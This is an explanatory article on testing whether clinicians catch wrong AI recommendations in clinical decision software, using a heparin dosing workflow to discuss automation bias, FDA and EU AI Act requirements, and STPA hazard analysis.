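# Scenario-based verification of human-AI decision workflows in safety-critical clinical software

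## Clinical software that relies on a clinician to catch its errors

Clinical decision support software uses a patient's data to advise the person treating them, offering output such as a likely diagnosis, a risk score, a warning or a dose. Much of the newer software uses artificial intelligence (AI), here meaning a model that has learned from past cases or texts instead of applying rules written by people. Manufacturers and hospitals usually leave the final decision to a clinician and rely on that clinician to reject wrong advice. Scenario-based verification tests whether clinicians do this by having them work through prepared cases, some with a wrong AI output, and recording their decisions.

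### One workflow, from the scale to the pump

Heparin slows blood clotting. Hospitals give it by continuous infusion to patients with a clot in a deep vein, and the dose must stay within a narrow range to keep the clot from growing without causing bleeding. Suppose a hospital has software that reads the patient's weight and latest clotting test from the electronic record and recommends an infusion rate in units per hour. A physician or nurse accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation, and the pump then runs at the rate that person has set. This sequence, from patient data to AI output to the clinician's review and the resulting action, is the decision workflow.

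Errors can occur before the model calculates anything. *Update on Medication Errors Associated with Incorrect Patient Weights* (Bailey, Gaunt and Grissinger, 2016) reviewed 1,291 reports from Pennsylvania healthcare facilities, of which 383 involved heparin and 300 involved confusion between pounds and kilograms. In one case, a heparin order automatically used an estimated admission weight of 63 kg for a patient who weighed 58 kg. The error was discovered only after blood tests had shown too strong an effect on two consecutive days. These reports did not concern AI, but a dosing model that reads the same field would use the same wrong weight. At 18 units per kilogram per hour, a patient who weighs 125 pounds (57 kg) needs about 1,020 units an hour. If the weight is recorded as 125 kg, the model would calculate 2,250 units an hour, even with correct arithmetic.

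AHRQ, the US government's healthcare quality research agency, describes providers moving from making decisions to reviewing AI output, with the clinician as the "final filter". Hospitals already rely on similar human checks without AI, and these sometimes fail. *St. Mary Medical Center gave a brain-bleed patient twice the needed drug* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025) reports that a patient with bleeding around the brain received more than twice the dose she needed of enoxaparin, a blood thinner related to heparin, after a nurse reported 125 pounds as 125 kilograms. The pharmacy had asked the care team to double-check the weight. The nurse answered "yes", but the hospital later determined that nobody had obtained a weight.

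In *Development and validation of a deep learning model to predict heparin response*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a model on intensive-care records to forecast a patient's clotting time, which a clinician would then use to judge the heparin dose. They classed 349 of 10,230 predictions (3.4%) as high-risk errors, meaning that the forecast was inside the target range but the true value was outside it. They intend the model to support dosing decisions, not automate them, so safety in those 349 cases would depend on a clinician doubting a forecast that looked safe. The study could not test whether clinicians would do this, because it used past records and no clinician saw the forecasts.

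The same gap affects their more hopeful result. Among out-of-range values that the model had predicted, clinicians had left the dose alone in 59.6% of cases and moved it the wrong way in 11.8%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model may offer better guidance in about 70% of cases, but that follows only if clinicians would have acted on the forecasts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, identifies a general and seldom examined assumption that a model's accuracy transfers to the clinician who uses it.

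Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the person. Let *A* be the share of recommendations that are right. Let *w* be the acceptance rate of wrong outputs, that is, the share of wrong recommendations that clinicians let through, and let *u* be the share of right recommendations that they replace with something worse. Leaving aside the clinician who rejects one wrong dose and picks another, the share of decisions that end badly is

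(1 − *A*) × *w* + *A* × *u*

A less accurate product can be part of a safer workflow if its users catch more of its errors. For example, two hypothetical products each make 1,000 dose recommendations. The first is right 95% of the time and its users accept 70% of the wrong recommendations, so 35 wrong doses reach patients. The second is right 90% of the time, but its display makes errors easy to spot and users accept only 20% of them, so 20 wrong doses reach patients. If users of both products also reject 2% of the correct recommendations, the total number of wrong decisions is 54 for the first product and 38 for the second.

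It matters that *w* and *u* are separate numbers. In *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, Tajima (2026) gives the joint error of clinician and AI as *R*(1 − *A*) + (1 − *R*)(1 − *p*), where *R* is the probability that the clinician follows the AI, *A* is the AI's accuracy and *p* is the clinician's own accuracy. This basic formula uses the same *R* for good and bad advice. If the software is right 80% of the time, a nurse who follows a random 80% of its recommendations has the same *R* as a nurse who follows all the correct ones and no others. Telling the two nurses apart requires showing them advice that is known to be wrong. Tajima also estimated how reliance varies with accuracy, using data from lay people predicting the outcomes of speed dates, and presents the resulting thresholds for nursing as illustrative.

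### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of checking it against other available information. A nurse who starts the heparin pump at the recommended rate without opening the page that holds the bed-scale weight shows automation bias even if the rate is correct, because the bias concerns how the nurse reached the decision. It can lead to two kinds of error.

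A commission error is acting on a wrong AI output. A well-known example involves computer readings of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. Patients in 10% of cases then received unnecessary drugs to treat the arrhythmia and prevent clotting.

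An omission error is a failure to act because the software gave no warning. For example, a doctor prescribes a medicine that interacts dangerously with one the patient already takes, no alert appears, and the doctor signs the order. A commission error is following a wrong output from the software. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested medical students for both. Its commission error was withholding a safe medicine because of a false alert, which can be mistaken for an omission error because the student left something out.

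The idea comes from aviation research. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people using a very reliable but imperfect computer aid in a simulated flight task missed events that the aid did not announce and followed wrong prompts that their fully reliable instruments contradicted. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives averages for the 80 students. Of the six events that the aid failed to announce, the aided group missed an average of 2.44 and the unaided group 0.18. Over all 100 events, however, the aided group did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68.

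That last pair of numbers shows that average performance can improve while performance on the dangerous cases falls sharply. A hospital that measured only overall accuracy before and after installing such an aid would have recorded the aid as a success.

Researchers often call the whole problem over-reliance. Alberdi (2009) warns that the word suggests a cause, and therefore a remedy, which is to train people to rely less. Training does not address every mechanism. Lyell and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which some people made commission errors after looking at all the information they needed, an effect researchers call looking but not seeing. A log showing that the nurse opened the weight page therefore does not establish that she caught the error, so the test has to measure the decision itself. "Over-reliance" is still a useful word if it means only the observable behaviour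 of following wrong advice.

Under-reliance, the opposite behaviour, means rejecting correct advice, and it can do just as much damage. In one of the Pennsylvania reports that Bailey and colleagues reproduce, a pharmacist typed a patient's weight into the dose field, so the order read 72 units of heparin per kilogram per hour instead of 12. The software issued a dose alert, which the pharmacist overrode. The infusion pump issued another, which the nurse bypassed by programming the pump manually. The patient received more than 5,000 units in about an hour, and a head scan afterwards showed no sign of acute injury.

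A test made up entirely of wrong outputs would be a poor one, because a clinician who rejected everything would pass it and then override an important, correct alert on the ward. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 paper on AI safety in healthcare, sets calibrated reliance under realistic workload and error conditions as the target. It adds that a clinician's presence is not enough if the clinician lacks the knowledge, attention or authority to step in.

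### Verification and validation

Engineers verify a product by using objective evidence to show that it meets a stated requirement. They validate it by using such evidence to show that its intended users can use it safely for its purpose.

A tester can verify the requirement "The screen shows the weight used for the dose" by opening the screen and looking for the weight. Many safeguards are this simple to verify. The Patient Safety Authority's *Catching Weight Errors in Real-Time* describes a hospital that added two alerts to its electronic record, one for an entry that implies an extreme body mass index and one for a weight that differs greatly from earlier ones. A tester can check both in minutes by entering implausible numbers.

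Inspecting the screen cannot show whether clinicians will reject a dangerous dose, because that depends on who is reading, how tired they are, how often the alert has been wrong that week and whether the correct weight is one click away or five. The test needs people, and engineers usually call it validation. But verification and validation can overlap. A manufacturer can write the clinicians' behaviour down as a requirement and set an acceptance criterion, which is the result, fixed before the test, that counts as a pass. For instance, the criterion might be that no more than 2 of 60 nurses start the pump at the dangerous rate. Watching the nurses then both verifies a stated requirement and validates the product in use. From here on, "scenario-based verification" covers the whole activity, including the part that a device engineer would call validation.

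### What a scenario contains

A scenario is a prepared case that specifies the patient, the AI output, the working conditions and the response that counts as safe.

The patient in the scenario is a 57 kg woman with a clot in her leg. The dosing field lists her weight as 125 kg, but the correct reading from that morning's bed scale is on another page of her record. The AI recommends a rate of 2,250 units an hour. This is the planted error, a wrong or missing AI output that the designers put into the scenario on purpose. The nurse is working a night shift with three other patients and gets a phone call halfway through the task. The safe response is not to start the pump at that rate. Reweighing the patient or holding the infusion while calling the pharmacist counts as safe, but reducing the rate by a tenth does not. The designers have to decide which responses count as safe before the first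 nurse starts the scenario, or they will end up deciding in the product's favour.

Most of the method's value comes from being able to change one part of a scenario while keeping the others the same. If the same patient is paired with a correct recommendation, the scenario measures under-reliance. If the recommendation is removed, the scenario becomes part of the control arm, in which clinicians work through the same cases without seeing the AI output. The control arm shows how often clinicians err unaided, which is needed to determine how many of the errors the software caused. For example, the students whom Lyell and colleagues tested missed about half of the planted prescribing errors when they had no decision support.

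Designers choose which hazards to include in the test scenarios from a use-related risk analysis, a table that lists user tasks, the possible errors in each, the harm that could result and the measure against it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls a user task critical if doing it wrongly or not doing it could cause serious harm. Checking a heparin rate would qualify. The test results can then support a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

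A scenario, like a software test case, fixes an input and an expected result, but in a test case the software produces the result. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes how researchers in a neonatal intensive care unit used test cases based on reported medication errors to tune the dose limits of infusion pumps. They started from 1.1 times the highest usual dose and chose limits that staff could override. Such tests can show that a limit triggers at the right dose, but in the Pennsylvania overdose the pump's alert appeared and the patient still got six times the intended rate.

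Benchmarks leave the clinician out too. They score a model's answers to a large set of questions against reference answers and average the results. *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Rehabilitation*, a 2026 review, warns that a model can score well overall while producing an occasional recommendation that would harm the patient, and recommends that evaluators document whether a human reviewer caught the error in time. A scenario starts from one of these harmful recommendations. Because the designers put it there, the scenario cannot show how often the model will produce one, so a safety argument also needs the benchmark figure.

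### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied clinicians' responses to wrong advice in several settings, which differ in experimental control, realism and cost. Experiments with images, risk scores, alerts or written cases give the most control, because every participant sees the same error under the same conditions and a control arm is easy to add. They are also comparatively cheap, so researchers can recruit many clinicians. But participants know that no patient is at risk, and they often have nothing else to attend to. Simulated wards and consultations restore the interruptions, colleagues and physical equipment of real care, but they require a room, a team and hours of clinical staff time, so their samples tend to be small.

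Records from software in clinical use have the realism that the other methods imitate, but they do not give researchers control over which errors occur. Researchers cannot ethically let a planted overdose reach a patient, so they must wait for the software to err by itself, then work out from the record what the right answer was and whether the clinician checked. Expert review of each case is not cheap, even though extracting data that a hospital already holds may be.

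Research so far has focused on controlled tests of diagnosis. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 88 covered diagnostic interpretation and 26 covered treatment decisions, the category that includes setting a heparin rate. Only 86 of the 140 compared clinicians working alone with clinicians using AI, and most measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. Laws and guidance now call for human oversight of clinical AI, yet Strong and colleagues found that studies often discuss accountability and patient safety but rarely include them in the main evaluation.

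## What regulators and standards ask of tests with users

Rules on user testing for medical devices best fit equipment such as infusion pumps, where the main worry is that a person will misread a display or press the wrong button. Software that gives advice can also cause harm when the user makes neither mistake, as when a nurse correctly reads and enters a recommended dose that is too high. Few rules or standards, if any, explicitly require manufacturers to show clinicians wrong AI outputs and count how many they accept, but some impose duties that are hard to meet in any other way.

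### From a table of tasks to a test

The basic US document is FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). Human factors engineering means using knowledge of people's behavior and limits to design a device they can use safely. The guidance is a recommendation, so a manufacturer can take another approach that satisfies the law. In slides explaining the guidance, FDA advised manufacturers to submit human factors data if their risk analysis shows that users could cause serious harm by doing a task wrongly or not doing it.

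The work starts with the use-related risk analysis. Fiala and Maiorana (2026), in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, a public briefing by two members of FDA's human factors team, set out the columns that the agency now recommends. For the heparin software, one row of the analysis might contain these entries:

| Column | Example entry |
|---|---|
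| User task | Check the recommended rate against the patient's weight before starting the pump |
| Possible use error | Nurse starts the pump at a rate based on the wrong weight |
| Hazardous situation | Patient receives more than twice the intended dose |
| Potential harm and severity | Major bleeding; severe |
| Critical task | Yes |
| Risk control measures | Weight and its source appear beside the rate; pump has a dose limit; instructions tell the nurse to confirm the weight |
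| Validation method | Simulated scenario with a wrong weight in the record |

The wording of the user task affects what counts as a use error. Suppose the manufacturer had instead listed two tasks, "read the recommended rate" and "enter the rate in the pump". A nurse who read 2,250 units an hour and entered 2,250 would have done both correctly and passed the test. The overdose counts as a use error only if the analysis lists checking the recommendation as a separate task.

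FDA's example table includes both simulated use and knowledge tasks as validation methods. In a knowledge task, a tester typically asks the user a question about the device. A nurse may answer correctly that she should confirm the weight before starting heparin, but not do it during a busy night shift. Knowledge tasks can reveal that users misunderstand an output, but they are poor evidence about automation bias.

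Fiala and Maiorana also explain that the analysis should cover every user task, critical or not, and that the validation test should arrange its tasks in the order of a natural workflow. In a test of the heparin software, the nurse should therefore come across the wrong weight while starting an infusion, because a separate exercise headed "weights" would tell her where to look.

The international usability standard for medical devices, IEC 62366-1, leads to a similar test. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on device regulation, lists the 2015 edition among the standards that FDA recognises. A manufacturer following the standard identifies hazard-related use scenarios, which are sequences of use that could lead to harm. It then includes all of them in its final test or selects a subset, for example by how severe the harm could be. For any AI product, a wrong recommendation is a foreseeable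 part of such a sequence, since a manufacturer that measures its model as right 95% of the time knows it is wrong 5% of the time. But the manufacturer could select only scenarios in which the software is right and the only danger is a confusing screen.

Usability engineers run formative evaluations during design to find problems they can still fix, and summative evaluations to test the final design. FDA's human factors validation test is summative. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) recommends using formative evaluations to find dangers early and generate ideas for test scenarios, then running the final test with representative users in simulated real-world conditions.

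In a formative round for the heparin software, five of six nurses might start the pump in the wrong-weight case because the bed-scale reading is on another page. The designers would move the reading next to the recommended rate and test again with other nurses. None of these results would count towards the safety claim, because the design was still changing, but they would show the manufacturer which planted errors are hard to spot. Leaving those errors out of the summative test would be difficult to justify.

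### The clinician's check as a risk control

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers that follow it to verify that each risk control measure is in place and that it works. When the measure is a human check, inspecting the screen and the manual can establish only that it is in place. Showing that it works requires a test with users, such as giving nurses a wrong patient weight and seeing whether they catch it.

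Engineers also rank risk controls by how much they depend on people. DiMe advises preferring inherently safe design and protective measures, such as alarms, to instructions and training. Heparin software that will not calculate a rate without a bed-scale reading from the same day is safer by design. A dose limit in the pump is a protective measure. A line in the manual telling the nurse to confirm the weight is an instruction, the weakest of the three. A manufacturer that relies on clinical review is often relying on little more than such an instruction, and it cannot ensure that the nurse pays attention. In the enoxaparin case, nobody had carried out the check, but the nurse's "yes" made it look complete.

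The missing evidence can change a risk estimate considerably. In the earlier hypothetical example, users let through 35 of the product's 50 wrong recommendations. If the manufacturer had assumed in its risk file that clinicians would catch 90% of wrong recommendations, it would have predicted 5 wrong doses instead of 35. A manufacturer that has never shown clinicians a wrong output has no direct evidence for the 90% figure, because it hasn't measured how often they accept wrong outputs.

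### What FDA expects to see

A manufacturer may not have to send all of this work to the regulator. On 29 May 2026, FDA (2026) announced final guidance on the human factors information that companies should include in applications to market a device. The guidance replaced a draft from December 2022, and FDA has applied it since 1 August. Companies answer up to four questions, called Decision Points, and their answers place the application in one of three categories.

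Decision Point A is whether the company is modifying an existing device. A new device is treated the same way if its interface is much the same as that of a product the company already sells and the company relies on that product's human factors information. In either case, Decision Point B is whether the interface, users, uses, environment, training or labelling have changed. If none of these has changed, the application falls into Category 1, and the company submits only a conclusion and a short summary.

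Completely new devices, and existing devices with such changes, go on to Decision Point C, which concerns critical tasks. A new device with no critical tasks falls into Category 2, as does a modified device whose changes neither add a critical task nor affect an existing one. For Category 2, the company explains why it is not submitting validation data. If there are relevant critical tasks, the next question, Decision Point D, is whether the application should include validation test data. If it should, the application is in Category 3 and needs a full report, including the use-related risk analysis and the test results.

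Decision Point D is the main change from the 2022 draft. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, explains that relevant critical tasks led straight to Category 3 under the draft. Companies can now argue that test data are unnecessary because the interface has a history of safe use, is not complex or has adequate risk controls. Maiorana describes this as a judgement on all the evidence, with the weight of each consideration depending on the device.

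FDA illustrates these categories with an implanted infusion pump. If the manufacturer enlarges the pump's drug reservoir without changing how doctors calculate or program the dose, the application is in Category 2. If it replaces the doctor's monochrome programming screen with a colour touchscreen, the application is in Category 3, because the change affects critical tasks on a complex interface with a history of use errors.

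According to Lenz, the guidance describes complex interfaces as ones that involve programming, monitoring or maintenance, or many steps such as connections and selections. AI advice does not fit this description well. The heparin software may show one number and an "Accept" button, which is easy to operate, but deciding whether to press the button may require the nurse to question a weight, recall a normal dose and search another page. Maiorana avoids a fixed definition of complexity, partly because features such as AI keep changing what the word means, and he lists clinical impact among the other considerations. FDA can therefore ask for test data on software that looks simple, though manufacturers can argue that they need not provide any.

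If a modification affects critical tasks but the existing risk controls still work, the guidance lets the company submit a rationale in place of new validation testing. The rationale must include "objective evidence that the risk controls remain effective" (quoted in Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*). If the control is a clinician's review, results from earlier tests with planted errors would be an obvious form of such evidence.

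Another of FDA's examples is harder to reconcile with what researchers know about automation bias. A company sells software that marks possible lesions during an examination of the digestive tract, and the company changes how well the algorithm detects them. The screen, users and instructions stay the same, so the application falls into Category 1 and includes no new human factors test data. FDA's sample text for this case is two paragraphs long.

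Doctors may behave differently with a new algorithm even if the screen stays the same. In an invented example, the old algorithm leaves 100 of every 1,000 lesions unmarked, and doctors find 60 of these themselves and miss 40. The new algorithm leaves only 50 unmarked, but doctors have learned to trust it and find just 5 of them, so they miss 45. A better algorithm may well reduce the total number of missed lesions, but testing the algorithm alone could not show whether it had.

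FDA has other ways to ask for evidence in such a case. Al-Faruque reports that requirements for specific device types still apply. FDA (2023) had already placed software that detects gastrointestinal lesions in class II, where devices must meet special controls written for their type.

The category determines only what a company submits. Fiala said that a Category 1 device must meet the same standard of validation testing as a similar Category 3 device. US regulations on quality management incorporate ISO 13485, an international standard under which manufacturers must include usability requirements among the inputs to a design. FDA also recommends that manufacturers keep their human factors records whether or not they submit them. Lenz expects that FDA may look at these records more closely during inspections, and she advises companies to be ready to share test results if reviewers ask. This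 gives hospitals limited assurance, because manufacturers need not state in the application whether they tested how clinicians respond to wrong outputs.

### FDA's draft guidance on AI

The US document that deals most directly with clinicians and AI is FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance issued on 7 January 2025. Davis, Forton and Henry (2026), of the medical device consultancy Emergo, reported in *Common Q&A from Emergo's Human Factors webinar* that it was still a draft on 30 June 2026 and that they had heard nothing about when FDA might finalise it. They advise manufacturers to consider the draft anyway because it generally reflects FDA's current thinking.

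In the draft, FDA tells manufacturers to consider the performance of the "human-AI team" as well as the model alone. For some devices, FDA suggests comparing whether the intended user does at least as well with the new device as without it or with another device. In medical imaging, researchers make this comparison in reader studies, in which doctors interpret images with and without the AI. The unaided readings serve as a control arm.

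A team comparison can still miss the main danger here. The students with the automated aid in the NASA flight experiment would have passed such a comparison despite the unannounced events they missed. A random sample may also contain too few dangerous errors. If a manufacturer draws 200 cases at random and its model is right 95% of the time, about 10 cases will have a wrong output, and only some of those errors will be dangerous. A good average over the 200 cases is therefore weak evidence of how clinicians respond to the dangerous ones. The manufacturer has to report the wrong-output cases separately, and usually has to add more of them.

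The draft's section on risk comes closer to requiring this. FDA quotes its 1996 rule on manufacturing practice, under which manufacturers should identify hazards "in both normal and fault conditions" and calculate the risks from user error in both. Any wrong recommendation falls under one of these conditions. For example, a dosing model that misreads the weight field has a fault, while one that works as designed but is wrong for an unusual patient is operating normally. In both cases the manufacturer has to estimate what the user will do next, though the rule does not require the estimate to come from a test.

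Appendix D of the draft, on usability, applies mainly to devices for which FDA does not require a human factors validation report, such as those without a critical task, and also covers risks below the level of serious harm. FDA warns that users of AI may not be able to "easily and independently verify" whether a recommendation is appropriate. Users can follow each step of a simple decision tree, but a deep neural network may give no explanation that they can fully check. FDA expects verification to be harder when users have little training in interpreting a model's output or must act urgently, or when the model has no evident biological mechanism or keeps changing through updates.

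If a manufacturer uses a usability test to support a risk control, FDA recommends that the test show that users can find the relevant information and apply it. For more complex devices, the appendix suggests a clinical feasibility study that records how users interpreted the outputs and what they did in response. Recording actions is the right approach, but the appendix does not ask for cases with wrong outputs. Without such cases, the results cannot show whether users understood the outputs or accepted them blindly.

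Consultants have interpreted the draft more broadly. Henry and Forton (2026), in *FDA's Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions*, conclude that manufacturers should consider over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias in the risk analysis. They also say that tests should assess whether users recognise when to override or question an output. Such a test would probably need to include at least one output that users should override. Among other safeguards, they suggest making users check the AI's work whenever its stated confidence falls below a threshold. That would help only with low-confidence errors, so a test of the safeguard would also need to include high-confidence errors.

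Davis and colleagues propose a practical way to limit the number of test cases. They compare AI outputs to alarms, for which manufacturers test representative examples from each category instead of every possible alarm. This works well for checking whether users understand what they see. But a correct recommendation of 2,250 units an hour for a 125 kg patient looks the same as a wrong one for a 57 kg patient whose record says 125 kg. Grouping outputs only by appearance would put both in one category, and manufacturers could then test only the correct one. Grouping them by type of error as well would put the two in separate categories.

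FDA also recommends that manufacturers fix their protocols and analysis plans before a validation study begins, and not adjust the model in response to the test results. For the main measures of performance, it generally does not accept an estimate without a confidence interval, which shows the uncertainty from testing a limited sample. If manufacturers applied that standard to the rate at which users accept wrong outputs, a test with 15 users would probably support only a rough claim.

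### Software outside the device rules

All of this applies only if the software is legally a medical device. In 2016, the US Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from that definition. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, an analysis by a law firm that advises software developers, summarises the four criteria for exemption. The software must not process medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, and its purpose must be to support a healthcare professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

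Under this fourth criterion, software can fall outside FDA's device rules if clinicians can review the basis of its recommendation, and the manufacturer then does not have to follow the human factors process. The statute refers to what the software is intended to enable, and the exemption does not depend on how often clinicians are measured to carry out the review or catch an error by doing so.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, dated 29 January 2026, explains how the agency applies the criteria. It superseded a version issued on 6 January. The January revision moved automation bias into the discussion of the fourth criterion. According to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, FDA is concerned that clinicians may rely too much on software recommendations, especially when time is short. National Law Review adds that FDA will consider how urgent the decision is and how much the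 software automates when it judges whether a clinician can review a recommendation independently.

Urgency is therefore important, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. Cooley's examples of regulated software include software whose recommendations need an immediate response, such as within 24 hours. On that reading, the heparin software would be a device, because the nurse needs a rate for tonight's infusion. Cooley also lists software that predicts a patient's response to treatment, which seems to include Liu and colleagues' model for forecasting clotting time under heparin.

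According to Cooley, the revision also lets software that gives a single recommendation qualify for the exemption, whereas FDA's 2022 guidance required more than one. A clinician given a single recommendation has to think of the alternatives to compare it with, so this change may extend the exemption to products whose errors are harder to notice. Scenarios could test whether errors are harder to notice in practice by showing one group a wrong dose alone and another group the same wrong dose alongside two other doses.

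Writing about the 6 January version, Cooley objects that FDA supports its concern about automation bias with only one article, which the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics published in 2004, before smartphones were widespread. The firm also argues that physicians make critical decisions under time pressure throughout their work.

The objection is a fair criticism of FDA's citation, but it does not show that automation bias is absent from medicine. The electrocardiogram study described in *Black Box Warning* is one piece of evidence that the bias occurs there. The age of the 2004 article is also a weak argument by itself, since familiarity with phones does not necessarily make a person better at noticing a wrong dose.

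FDA's position depends on the more specific claim that urgency makes clinicians less able to review advice independently. One aerospace article is weak support for a rule that can determine whether a hospital product is a medical device. Physicians' experience with urgent decisions is not enough evidence either, because physicians who are used to deciding quickly may not be able to catch a software error quickly. A direct test would give clinicians the same wrong recommendations with either two or twenty minutes to respond, include a control arm for each time limit, and compare the results.

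FDA's two documents on software are also in tension. In the AI draft, FDA warns that users may be unable to verify a complex model's recommendations, but the exemption for decision support applies only if users can review the basis for those recommendations. A manufacturer that claims the exemption for a product built on a deep neural network would have to explain how a clinician can review that basis. According to Covington's summary, the 2026 guidance does not address AI.

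### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and intervene to prevent harm. Those people must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or override it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it automatically ("automation bias" in the article). The EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties in July 2026, so providers do not yet have to comply with Article 14.

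The reference to automation bias is unusually direct for a law, but awareness is a modest goal. A provider could point to a training course that explains the term, and the nurse who took it may still start the pump at 2,250 units an hour. The duty to make overriding possible is more useful to a tester. A working "Reject" button meets that duty in a narrow sense, but showing that clinicians can oversee the system effectively requires cases in which they should reject something.

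Davis and colleagues see no significant differences between the AI Act and FDA's draft on these subjects, although the Act refers to human factors less explicitly. They also say that FDA seems to review human factors work in more detail than some notified bodies, the organisations that assess medical devices for the EU market. Two manufacturers with similar written requirements could therefore face quite different questions about their evidence.

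### How the requirements compare

The table lists what each document requires and, separately, how it treats planted errors. "Permits" means that a manufacturer can use scenarios with wrong AI outputs to meet the requirement but is not expressly required to.

| Document | Status | What the manufacturer has to show or provide | Scenarios with wrong AI outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA human factors guidance (2016) | Current recommendation | Users can perform critical tasks without errors that could cause serious harm | Permits; hard to avoid if checking the output is a critical task |
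| IEC 62366-1 | International standard | Results of a final evaluation based on selected hazard-related use scenarios | Permits; depends on which scenarios the manufacturer selects |
| ISO 14971 | International standard | Each risk control is in place and works | Permits; hard to avoid if the clinician's check is a risk control |
| FDA guidance on human factors content (2026) | Recommendation, applied since 1 August 2026 | A summary, a rationale or a full report with test results, depending on the category | Covers what to submit, not how to design the test |
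| FDA draft guidance on AI (2025) | Still a draft on 30 June 2026 | Users can find, understand and apply the information; for some devices, how well user and AI perform together | Permits; the usability appendix does not ask for them |
| FDA guidance on clinical decision support (2026) | Current recommendation, reissued on 29 January 2026 | For exemption from the device rules, clinicians can independently review the basis of a recommendation | Covers whether software is a device, not how to test it |
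| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law; high-risk duties postponed | People can oversee the system, override it and remain aware of automation bias | Permits; sets no test method |

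## Building a set of scenarios from a hazard analysis

Device rules largely let manufacturers choose which wrong outputs they test, so a manufacturer could pass by choosing errors that anyone would notice. A hazard analysis makes this harder because, before anyone writes a scenario, it lists the ways the workflow could hurt a patient. The designers then state the safe response to each hazard, check that a clinician could detect the error, rank the hazards by harm and choose the working conditions. Finally, an independent panel sets the correct answers, and the designers pilot the scenarios.

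The invented heparin software can serve as the example for every step. At 18 units per kilogram per hour, a patient who weighs 80 kg (176 pounds) needs 1,440 units an hour, but the software recommends 3,168 if it reads the 176 as kilograms.

### Mapping the workflow

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that treats safety as a control problem. Analysts draw the system as a set of loops. In each loop, a human or machine controller sends control actions to a process and receives feedback about it. In the *STPA Handbook*'s example of aircraft wheel brakes, the pilots and an automatic brake unit are controllers, braking is a control action, and wheel speed is feedback.

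In the heparin workflow, the nurse controls the pump by setting its rate. The feedback she receives includes the patient's weight, clotting tests, platelet counts and any signs of bleeding. The software receives some of the same data and sends her a recommendation. A physician controls the treatment through an order, and a pharmacist may be able to stop it.

The handbook works out the feedback that each controller needs from that controller's responsibilities. Pilots must disable the automatic brake unit if it malfunctions, so they need to know that it is malfunctioning, and the cockpit therefore needs some indication of faults. The same reasoning applies to the nurse:

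| Nurse's responsibility | What she needs to know | Where she can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a rate based on a wrong weight | The patient's weight and the weight the software used | Bed-scale page; recommendation screen |
| Act on a dangerous fall in platelets | The last few platelet counts | Laboratory page |
| Reject a rate based on an old result | When the laboratory took the sample, and whether there is a newer one | Recommendation screen; laboratory page |

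An empty cell in the last column would be a design fault, and the manufacturer would have found it without testing anyone.

Analysts who draw the map from a procedure manual may miss how staff actually work. The University of York's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements* suggests interviews and simulations with clinicians as one way to find and check safety requirements. In its example, an autonomous infusion pump for intensive care, the requirements include a manual override and alerts that do not overload staff. Interviews about the heparin software might reveal that nurses set the pump first and click "Accept" later, when they catch up on their records. The test would then have to measure the rate on the pump, because the click would come after the decision.

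### Listing the unsafe actions

In STPA, an unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and under worst-case conditions, so its description has to include the context. For example, a rate of 3,168 units an hour is the intended dose for a 176 kg patient but an overdose for an 80 kg patient.

The handbook gives four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. Analysts go through all four for every action on the map:

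| Type of unsafe action | Example with heparin |
|---|---|
| The controller does not provide an action that is needed | The nurse does not stop the infusion or call a physician although the platelet count has halved |
| The controller provides an action that causes a hazard | The nurse starts the pump at 3,168 units an hour for an 80 kg patient |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The nurse raises the rate because of a low clotting result that a newer, high result has overtaken |
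| A continuous action stops too soon or lasts too long | The nurse ends the infusion a day early because the software marks the course as complete |

One event can fit two rows. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) classifies a person's failure to overturn a wrong recommendation, perhaps through automation bias, as an action not provided when needed. By that reading, the nurse in the second row also failed to reject the recommendation. The designers can use either description, as long as they count the event once and define it by something they can observe, such as the rate on the pump.

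The next step in STPA is to ask why each unsafe action might happen. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, sorts the explanations into four classes according to where the control loop fails. The controller may act unsafely despite good feedback, or may receive bad feedback. A good action may also go wrong on its way to the process, or the process may behave unsafely. Suppose the record shows both the wrong weight, 176 kg, and the correct bed-scale reading, and the nurse uses the wrong one. She had good feedback, so this case can be used to test for automation bias. If every page shows 176 kg, the feedback is bad, and a nurse who trusts it may be reasoning well.

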